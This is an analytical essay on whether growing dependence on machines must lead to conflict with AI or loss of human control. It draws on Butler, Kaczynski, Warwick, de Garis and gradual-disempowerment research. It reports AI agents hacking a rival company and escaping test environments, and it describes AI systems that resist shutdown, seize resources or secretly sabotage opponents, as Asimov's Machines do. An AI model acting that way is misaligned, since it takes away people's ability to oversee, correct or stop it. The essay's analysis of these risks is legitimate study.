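# Whether Growing Dependence on Machines Must End in Conflict and Loss of Human Control

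## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Since the English writer Samuel Butler first published the idea in 1863, some people have argued that the more humans depend on machines, the more certain it becomes that the two will come into conflict or that machines will rule humans. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the argument more pressing because AI systems can take over decisions as well as labour. Some AI developers are now among those who take the argument most seriously.

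### Who is worried, and how much

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making the aims of AI systems match human values, echoed the warning and put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* This is his personal estimate, and others give higher ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, once OpenAI's head of alignment and now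 on its board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees a bigger danger in a few companies controlling AI.

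Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it highly plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. As the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named misuse by people, 28.2% named structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions, and only 20.4% (21 people) named AI systems with the wrong aims. The sample is small, and nearly half of the respondents expect AI to do good on balance.

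The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, before today's AI agents. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of those researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes a median of about 10% from the same group's surveys, possibly because the 2023 survey had several versions of the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's questions were framed around extinction.

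Survey results on AI risk depend heavily on the question asked. When a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, so these answers are compatible with estimates of that size. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The question did not cover a future in which people survive but no longer control anything. The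 Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet included permanent loss of control when it polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and others said that nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

That last group has a point. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method yields these odds, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and the loss of human control over society to others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The figures are best read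 as a sign that many people close to the technology take the danger seriously and few of them think it certain. The public is more alarmed. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

The alarm is partly about what AI agents can now do. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents answer email, make sales calls, compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts, the Los Angeles Times reports, and AI has helped to solve decades-old mathematical problems and design new viruses. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that developers approved in May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage in January 2025. AI finished about 1% of research and development tasks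 there with people only supervising early in 2026, and 26% in August, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. Agents also do things nobody wanted. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company to solve a problem.

### The argument in five steps

Writers have put the argument in many ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. People hand work to machines because each handover pays. A firm that lets an agent answer its routine email saves money this month, and a competitor that refuses has higher costs.
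2. Going back becomes costly. The staff who used to answer the email leave, their successors never learn how, and customers come to expect a reply within seconds.
3. Machines come to need people less. People still build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. As machines take over that work too, *AI independence* rises: the share of its output that an AI system could keep up with no human help.
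4. The aims of machines differ from people's. An "aim" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards, with or without any feelings behind it.
5. One side acts against the other. AI systems resist a shutdown, for example, or people try to cut off systems that have the means to stop them.

The argument begins with how much people depend on machines, which covers the handovers and the difficulty of going back. It then turns to AI independence, which concerns how much machines depend on people. AI independence could stay low for a long time while human reliance grows, so showing that we cannot live without machines is not enough to show that they will rule us.

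The main views differ over which of the argument's five steps they dispute. Those who expect a fight, as Butler did, accept all five. Those who fear *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI, think people could lose control without either side acting against the other. Writers who apply theories of war to AI doubt that differing aims alone lead to a clash. They look for the cause in the way AI's growing power undermines any bargain. Those who trust in mutual need dispute that machines will come to need people so much less. Those who think people can stay in charge deny that reversing the dependence must become too hard, or that machines' aims must differ from people's in any way that matters.

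Suppose each of the argument's five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. At 95% a step, it is about 77%. These inputs are invented, but the argument makes the ending certain only if every step is certain. The result is the chance of a clash by this route, so a low figure would not mean that human control is safe. If the people who fear gradual disempowerment are right, humans could lose control before the last step.

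### Dependence, clash and alignment

*Dependence* means that one side would lose a great deal if the other stopped doing its part. A commuter who takes the train every day depends on it if she has sold her car, but not if the car is still in her garage. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of dependence unless one also knows how much worse the alternatives are.

*Interdependence* is mutual dependence, though not always equal. If a dairy farmer falls out with the only creamery within driving distance, the farmer loses a whole income, while the creamery loses one of its fifty suppliers. The creamery therefore has more *leverage*, the power to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it.

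A *clash* is a contest in which people and AI systems knowingly act against each other, with or without violence. It resembles a dispute in which a tenant changes the locks and the landlord calls the bailiffs. If a driverless car hits a cyclist because of a faulty sensor, that is an accident rather than a clash, even though it may be just as deadly.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what people want. A taxi driver who earns by the mile and takes the long way round is poorly aligned with the passenger, even though both want to reach the station. A *misaligned* system has aims that conflict with people's, and the conflict can be slight or total.

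*Instrumental pressure* means that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Similarly, a student who hasn't chosen a career still benefits from good grades, savings and useful friends, because these help in nearly any career. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier passage by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, arguing that an AI system could be indifferent to people and still wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who adds that human bodies are themselves made of useful material.

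The argument that differing aims will lead to conflict usually relies on competition for resources. It doesn't require hatred or rebellion, because two parties that want quite different things can still want the same electricity. How strongly this supports the conclusion is less clear, since the value of extra resources depends on the goal. A system with an open-ended goal and years to pursue it gains a lot from a second data centre, while one whose whole task is to translate one page and stop gains almost nothing. Tests of AI behaviour are needed to show whether real systems behave as the reasoning predicts.

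### What it means to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A fuller wording from the same review, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the term more broadly. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon until someone shut it down would fit the European definition but not the one in Bengio's review. Much of the news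 about agents breaking out of their test environments concerns recoverable cases like this.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, as it defines the term, though they were getting better at working on their own. That judgement is now ten months old, and in September Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" over the past year in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research.

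Neither definition explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to choose goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. And the parts of the system must work toward roughly the same goals as the whole. A city that has handed its power grid to AI could lose control because its engineers no longer understand the readings, because they understand them but cannot act in time, or because the council has stopped asking what the grid is for.

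So disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system, much as airline passengers get where they want to go without flying the plane. This second possibility matters more for the hopeful views. Control also comes in levels, so a warehouse manager may lose control of the shifts while the board keeps control of the company.

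Chin and colleagues' definition is too broad to single out what Butler or Hubinger fear. By their own account, it implies that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. Bengio's requirement that there be no clear way back narrows the term. Together, the two approaches support a working definition of *loss of control* as a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and have no practical way to regain that power.

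People could reach that state quickly or slowly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that the tests AI companies run on their models typically cover the sudden kind. Sudden loss involves an event that someone could in principle date, such as a system copying itself onto computers its makers cannot reach. In gradual loss, people delegate work to AI systems for so long that they can no longer check how it is done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes gradual loss as AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence, and also allows for people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers the gradual form more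 likely. If so, tests designed to detect an escape could find nothing even as people gradually lose control in other ways.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call conflict or loss of control inevitable may mean that it is certain whatever anyone does, that it is certain unless people change what they are doing, or only that it is likely.

Even the most pessimistic people in the current debate seldom mean that the outcome is inevitable in the way the death of the sun is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim about superhuman AI built with present methods. In September 2026, 22 researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio and senior scientists from the big AI companies, warned that AI which improves itself could escape human control and, at the extreme, lead to extinction. They stressed that this was not inevitable, according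 to InternetUA's *ШІ може почати вдосконалювати сам себе* (2026). They also proposed resident inspectors inside AI companies and ways to pause development, as 정 reports, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Williams's 70% is a claim about what is likely if nobody steers. Hubinger's figure, a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone, is serious but does not amount to "likely" in the ordinary sense.

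So expert opinion does not support the claim that the outcome is certain whatever anyone does. Anyone who holds that view must defend it by argument alone, showing that each of the five steps would happen despite determined efforts to prevent it. The ship-and-rocks version requires only that the present course leads to conflict and loss of control, and it leaves open whether anyone can still change that course. That depends largely on how hard it has become to go back. If no company or government can do so without unacceptable harm to itself, an outcome that was certain only if nobody changed course becomes certain in practice.

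## The view that dependence on machines must end in a fight

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. His letter is partly a joke, but it ends by calling for war against machines, and it contains much of what later writers have said about dependence on them.

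### Butler's letter of 1863

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants and animals. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thinks they may one day drive clocks to extinction. The small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe is the remnant of a broad, flat foot that once kept the hot pipe off the table. Usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for animals, because makers copy what works and drop the rest. People keep preferring machines that are stronger and need less watching, so they are gradually giving them a power of self-regulation that Butler says will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.

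Butler expects these successors to be kind. People will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines will look after people because they need them to supply fuel, do repairs and build the next generation. If every animal in Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped at the same time, he argues, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines would fare at least as badly if people disappeared. Until machines can reproduce, they rely entirely on people to continue their kind. In an early form of the worry about AI independence, he adds that people would like nothing better than to give machines that ability too.

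His farmyard example is less reassuring than it seems. Victorian Britain could not have managed without its cattle, but people still controlled them, which shows that two sides can badly need each other while one makes all the decisions.

Butler's next step is weaker because it treats tending machines as obeying them. He sees more and more people spending their lives tending machines, calls them slaves, and concludes that machine supremacy is only a matter of time. But a gardener can spend his life tending roses without taking orders from them. Butler later tried to strengthen the point with the example of a railwayman, which Atmore (2014) retells in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*. The engine driver believes he can stop the train whenever he likes. In fact he stops it when the signalman tells him to or when something blocks the line. He does so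 because the railway company pays him and would otherwise sack him, so his master is the company rather than the machine.

Breeding machines for usefulness is also unlikely to produce tyrants, just as shepherds who bred dogs for usefulness got sheepdogs. Butler's future machines have no ambition, greed or jealousy, and he gives no reason why they would want anything that people would refuse them. He therefore writes a lot about people handing over control and very little about machines and people having different aims. The only violence in the letter is Butler's call for people to destroy every machine of every kind at once and go back to the way their earliest ancestors lived.

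### Does being unable to destroy machines mean being ruled by them?

Butler foresees the objection that people could not destroy their machines in the world as it is. He replies that this would prove his case, because it would mean that "the mischief is already done" and that people are contented slaves. This leaves the reader no way to disagree, since Butler holds that we should destroy the machines if we can and takes any inability to do so as proof that we have already lost.

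People might be unable to destroy their machines because the machines would stop them, because millions would starve, or because hardly anyone wants to. Only the first of these looks much like slavery, but Butler's test counts all three. The same test would make people slaves of wheat, since a population anywhere near the present size could not live without crops. London could not close its sewers without an epidemic, but it still controls them because it can reroute, repair or replace them. Losing control means losing that power to direct and correct, and a city can keep it for centuries while still depending on its sewers.

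Part of Butler's argument survives the objection, because a way out gives people little leverage if using it would do them too much harm. A tenant who cannot afford to move is in a weak position when the rent goes up, even though she is free to leave. Butler's last step works better as a point about bargaining power, which is a matter of degree, than as a proof of slavery.

### What it would cost to go back

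Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who discovers a hidden country with roughly the technology of medieval Europe. His pocket watch horrifies the inhabitants. Three chapters quote from the treatise that persuaded their ancestors to give up machinery, and its argument is much better than the letter's.

The treatise begins its case about dependence with a thought experiment in which all machines vanish, down to the last knife and scrap of clothing, together with all food made with their help and all knowledge of how to build more. Humanity, it says, would die out in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers who would soon be worse off than monkeys. Because the experiment takes away knowledge as well as tools, it measures how much people rely on everything they have ever learned to make. A country that lost only its newest machines would still have spades,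 books and some old people who remembered how things used to work. The experiment rules out Butler's earlier call for war on every machine, so the treatise asks people to destroy only the machines they can spare.

His next argument, about steam, is stronger. Steam power allowed the population to grow, and the extra people now need food. Withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without increasing the food supply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can feed ten million people with muscle and horses and twenty million with steam. With ten million inhabitants, it would lose some comforts by giving up steam, but with twenty million, it would lose the food for half of them. Giving up steam therefore does more harm each year as the population grows, even if people act sensibly and machines have no desires.

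The author concludes that people should end their dependence on machines now and accept the suffering this causes, because waiting would make it worse. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that opens the treatise, he calls existing machines harmless but fears how quickly they are changing, and wants people to check them while they still can. His reasoning is sound for people who are sure to end their dependence eventually. For anyone else, the growing difficulty of ending it is just as good a reason to remain dependent, so the author also has to show that remaining dependent would be intolerable.

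### A bondage too gentle to fight over

The treatise offers surprisingly little argument that dependence on machines must end in a fight. It reports that some people expect machines to rule and do not mind, because they think the change will be too gradual to shock anyone and no "clashing of desires" will lead to a fight. In their view, machines may war among themselves, with people as their agents, but people will be better off than before as long as they remain useful to the machines. The author does not call this false. He says that he shrinks from it in horror, just as he would lose all self-respect if he believed that one of his ancestors had been another kind of creature. His case for destroying the machines therefore rests on pride. For readers in 1872, the comparison was a joke about people offended by Darwin's claim that humans descended from apes.

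It is unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this. Atmore calls the novel an exercise in irony, while in a preface to *Erewhon* Butler regrets that some reviewers took the machine chapters for an attack on Darwin's theory. Still, the argument that people would be content under machines exposes a real gap in the view that dependence must end in a fight, because people who are comfortable in bondage may have nothing to fight about. Its weakness is that it assumes people will remain profitable to keep, as working horses were until tractors arrived.

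The best-known later version of the story in which people lose control without a fight comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and wounded many others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post (1995) printed his long essay against industrial society under duress in September of that year. In one passage, he supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without the machines seizing power or people handing it over on purpose. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people do keep control, he expects a tiny elite to hold it and to have no further use for everyone else.

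In his line about suicide, Kaczynski makes the same mistake as Butler does in the last step of his argument, because he considers only turning off every machine at once. A hospital that cannot turn off all its computers can still replace the one that misreads scans. His point about complexity is harder to answer, because doctors who can no longer judge the readings do not know which computer to replace. Kaczynski himself did not think the outcome was inevitable, since he thought a revolution could stop it.

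Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names the passage's author only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) condemns the murders but sees "some merit in the reasoning". He quotes the passage at length but builds his own case mostly on other grounds. He argues that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying devices could multiply, unlike bombs. He also borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's analogy with the northern mammals that wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, though governments could delay this for a long time by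 taxing the robots' output.

Moravec's argument includes a conflict of interest, which Kaczynski's lacks, but it doesn't involve human dependence. The marsupials did not rely on their competitors. Joy proposes giving up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States gave up biological weapons, and he thinks there is still time to do it.

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was gloomier. He argued in Times Higher Education that nobody could switch off the Internet because "we are too dependent on it", and that adding intelligence to it would end in a complete loss of control. He added that an army that switched off its own machines would be at the mercy of an enemy that did not. This is a stronger reason than convenience, because it holds even when everyone involved would prefer to do without the machines. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*,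 he wrote that machines able to modify themselves might develop something like a will to survive and resist being turned off, which would turn dependence into conflict. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva replied in a review that people could use other machines against any that rebelled. That would work only if the other machines stayed under human control, but it shows that writers from Butler to Warwick assume all machines would be on the same side.

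### Machines as parts of people

The other reply in *Erewhon* treats machines as limbs that happen to be outside the body. A spade extends the hand, spectacles extend the eye, a pocket-book serves as a memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view people and machines are not two sides, and people can no more go to war with their machines than with their own legs. Atmore considers this the novel's only serious attempt to answer the treatise. Butler had some sympathy with it. In his preface to *Erewhon*, he mentions a second article for the *Press* that looked at machines from a different point of view, and says that he reused it in the book.

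Critical Posthumanism, a website about ideas of what it means to be human, points out that both of the novel's writers assume people should be masters of their tools. But other passages suggest that machines have shaped how people think and feel as much as people have shaped machines. If so, an original, independent humanity never existed, and smashing the machines could not bring it back.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar case about the mind, arguing that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, where someone else would recall it. Because Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of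 his memory.

An AI assistant could be as readily available as Otto's notebook and far more useful. But unlike the notebook, whose entries don't change on their own, an assistant can be altered overnight by a company, and a user who trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook may be slow to notice. Even a real part of the body can harm the rest, as in autoimmune disease. The limb reply shows that dependence need not create an opponent, but not that whatever people depend on will do what they want. The comparison to a limb also becomes weaker the more a machine acts on its own.

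Warwick tried to make a machine part of his body. In August 1998 a surgeon put a chip in his arm, and for nine days the doors and lights of his department responded to him as he walked by. In 2002 he closed his hand in New York and a robotic hand 3,400 miles away in Reading copied the movement, as Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes. In *Cyborg 1.0* (2000), he argued that people who stay separate from intelligent machines will become second-class citizens, and that linking brains to computers would let humans "hang in there a bit longer". BCS Edinburgh (2001), announcing one of his talks, claimed more confidently that a physical link would let people stay in control however intelligent the machines became. Elon Musk has since given a similar reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants.

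Warwick's experiment showed that human nerves can control a distant robotic hand, but the hand had no aims of its own, so the experiment could not show that a person can control a machine more intelligent than he is. Merging with machines also makes it harder to separate from them. When the first implant came out, Warwick felt as though a friend had died, and he suspected that he might be unable to part with the next one even if it harmed him. He thought that people with implants might come to value machines above other people's lives and look down on anyone without one. If that happened, people would have avoided a conflict with machines by changing their own values, and they might have started one with people who had no implants.

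Joy also doubts that whatever came out of such a merger would be human in any sense we understand. When he described his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered, much as the contented voice in *Erewhon* had, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

### A war between people

In 2008, Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who was working in China on a project to build an artificial brain, predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times the capacity of a human brain. He calls those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to turn themselves into artilects. In his account, this merging with machines does not keep the peace, because the Cyborgs' growing presence in daily life alarms the Terrans and makes them strike sooner.

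The Terrans argue that artilects might decide to exterminate people, and that nobody could rule this out because engineers would evolve such machines by trial and error instead of designing them. They believe people could not defeat artilects once they exist, so they would rather kill a few million Cosmists beforehand than risk everyone. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves. Dependence contributes to the conflict only by preventing a peaceful solution. By that time the artificial-brain industry is the largest in the world and rival armies cannot risk falling behind in it, so neither business nor government will stop voluntarily.

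De Garis has weak evidence for his forecast of billions of deaths late in this century. He gets the number by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50–100 million), which ignores that no war since 1945 has come close to that trend. He also reports that when he asks his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, each side usually gets between 40% and 60% of the vote, but this does not show that people would kill each other over the issue. His technical forecasts have also been poor. For example, he expected handheld devices to store one bit on every atom by about 2020, which has not happened.

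He is right that people might fight over machines long before they fight against them. Butler imagined this too in *Erewhon*, where the inhabitants argue for years about whether to spare a kind of mangle used by washerwomen, then destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, and civil wars follow that nearly ruin the country. Kaczynski wanted a struggle between ordinary people and those who run the technological system. Such wars could be as deadly as any clash with machines, but they would be wars between people about machines.

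### Why dependence alone does not lead to a clash

Depending on something makes it expensive to lose, and that is usually a reason not to attack it. Let *L* be the harm that people suffer under the present arrangement and could end by defeating the machines, let *p* be their chance of winning, and let *D* be the cost of doing without the machines, which people pay whether they win or lose. Leaving aside the damage done by the fighting itself, a fight is worth it only if

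*p* × *L* > *D*.

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water and power and diverts electricity to its own purposes, which harms the residents by 30 units. Doing without the system would harm them by 20. With an 80% chance of winning, they could expect a fight to gain them 24 and lose them 20, so they might try it. Ten years later, the engineers who could run the pumps by hand have retired, and doing without the system would harm the residents by 60. Even a certain victory would then gain them only 30, so a fight would not be worthwhile. These figures are invented to illustrate the direction of the effect. As *D* rises, people put up with more, so growing dependence by itself should lead to submission rather than war. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that needs people for fuel and repairs, and it is the starting point for those who trust mutual need to keep the peace.

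People sometimes do fight over what they depend on, to capture it rather than destroy it. Villagers below a dam might storm it because they cannot live without the water. But they have no reason to do this while the water flows, unless they believe that whoever runs the dam has other plans for the water and is about to close the gates.

The first of those beliefs is that machines and people have opposed aims. Competition for resources would be enough to make their aims opposed. Moravec's robots compete with people because both need the same matter and energy, but the machines in Butler's 1863 letter don't compete with people for resources.

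Unequal need matters because it leaves only one side with a strong reason to avoid a fight. If the city's AI system could generate its own power and make its own repairs, it would lose little in a fight, while the residents would still lose a great deal. Even then, the residents would be more likely to give way than to fight. A fight would happen only if they refused a demand, or if the system gained more from getting rid of them than from being obeyed.

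Finally, one side must have a reason to act now rather than next year. The Terrans fear that machines will soon be too strong for them to defeat, and the Erewhonian treatise points to the speed at which machines are changing. Both argue for preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. That argument would be just as strong for people who did not depend on machines at all.

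## The view that people lose control without a fight

People who depend heavily on machines will put up with a great deal before fighting them. They might lose control without a clash, by handing over one job after another until nobody needs them or has to listen to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people's work, taxes, consent and attention. AI that supplies these things better or more cheaply would remove that reason, even if no AI system plotted against anyone.

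### Earlier versions of the idea

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four giant computers called Machines run the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small errors that should not happen. The people who suffer from them have links to a society that opposes the Machines, and Byerley wants to suppress it for sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity is better off under their guidance, so they ruin the careers of those who might remove them, and they keep this secret to avoid anger. Calvin thinks this may be for the best, since people were always at the mercy of economic forces. The story still contains a small conflict, because the Machines act against their opponents.

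Later versions of this view do not depend on such a purpose. In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that goes out "with a whimper". In his account, AI systems are good at pursuing what people can measure, such as reported crimes or quarterly profits, and much worse at pursuing what people care about, such as being safe. As the systems grow more capable, the gap between the two widens, and people gradually lose the ability to close it.

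Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagined a "production web" of companies that have automated their own management and trade mainly with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve anybody. By the time people are sure that they don't, food, power and transport depend on the companies so heavily that stopping them would do too much harm. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included the scenario in a 2023 survey of AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar, but they also explain why governments and the public would fail to step in.

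### What has kept institutions on people's side

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, sue or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because institutions need them. A factory that poisons its workers, for example, soon has no one to run it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can easily underrate this second kind of influence, since no society has ever had to do without it.

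In the economy, firms pay people because they need labour, and people spend their wages, so production roughly follows what people want. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of income and more of the economy consists of AI-run firms supplying each other. People might still live well while their share of spending shrinks. If their income doubled while the economy grew fiftyfold, that share would fall to a twenty-fifth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities, as in Moravec's forecast.

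Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas have depended on living people to spread them. A sect that forbade farming would starve, and its teaching would mostly die with it. The ideas that lasted have therefore usually been compatible with keeping people alive and productive. AI systems that write, argue and keep people company can spread an idea even if it harms the people who believe it. They can also produce and adapt ideas faster than people can judge them.

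States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers depend on troops to obey orders to fire on a crowd, and troops have sometimes refused. AI could collect taxes, process permits and watch the streets. Politicians might still officially make the decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But plantation owners needed their slaves, and life on a plantation could still be terrible. Being needed protects people only if they can leave, organise or refuse to work, so the argument is strongest for countries where people already have those freedoms.

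### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and the other 20% from companies. After a few decades of automation, wages supply 10% and companies that run AI supply 90%. These figures are invented, but they help trace how such a shift affects the government's reasons for listening to its citizens.

Suppose a wave of strikes cuts taxable wages by a quarter. This would once have cost the treasury 20 units, enough to make ministers negotiate, but now it costs 2.5. Suppose a better school system costs 5 units a year and raises wages by a tenth. It used to bring in 8 units, more than it cost, but now it brings in 1, a net loss of 4. Meanwhile, if companies threaten to move a tenth of their taxable business abroad, the treasury could lose 9 units, up from 2. A treasury that considered only its income would spend less time on citizens and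 more on the owners of data centres.

These shares do not show whether people are poor. If total revenue had grown from 100 units to 800, a tenth of it would be 80, and wages might be as high as before. But the state could do without the wage-earners' contribution far more easily than it once could.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a state to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Their governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, so the comparison is better evidence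 that people would lose their political voice than that they would become poor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot.

Elections give governments a reason to heed people who bring in no revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. A party that promised every adult a share of the 90 units could do very well. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal identity through companies with human owners, relies on this reply that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud expects that citizens who live on a state income would become something like full-time activists, since persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get ahead. He means this as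 a warning, but these citizens would also have plenty of time to organise.

Someone still has to carry out the result of a vote. Today thousands of clerks, judges, police officers and soldiers do this, and any of them can refuse to help a government that has lost an election and will not leave. If AI systems that obey the government do those jobs, the refusals stop. Courts have the same weakness, because a ruling against the government counts only if somebody enforces it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone. The citizens in the example can still regain control while elections can remove their government, but the state has lost one of its main reasons to keep those elections honest.

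### How the pressure spreads

People usually correct one institution by using another. They pass laws when markets hurt them, and they campaign when the law is unjust. The most worrying part of Kulveit and colleagues' account is that these corrections may stop working if the economy, the state and culture all move in the same direction.

A haulage company that replaces its drivers with AI has more money for lobbying and advertising. A government that increasingly relies on taxes from such companies has reason to grant their requests. AI-made news and entertainment, much of it paid for by the same companies, may make objections seem old-fashioned. Each change makes the next one easier, and the drivers who might have resisted now have less money, less political influence and a smaller audience.

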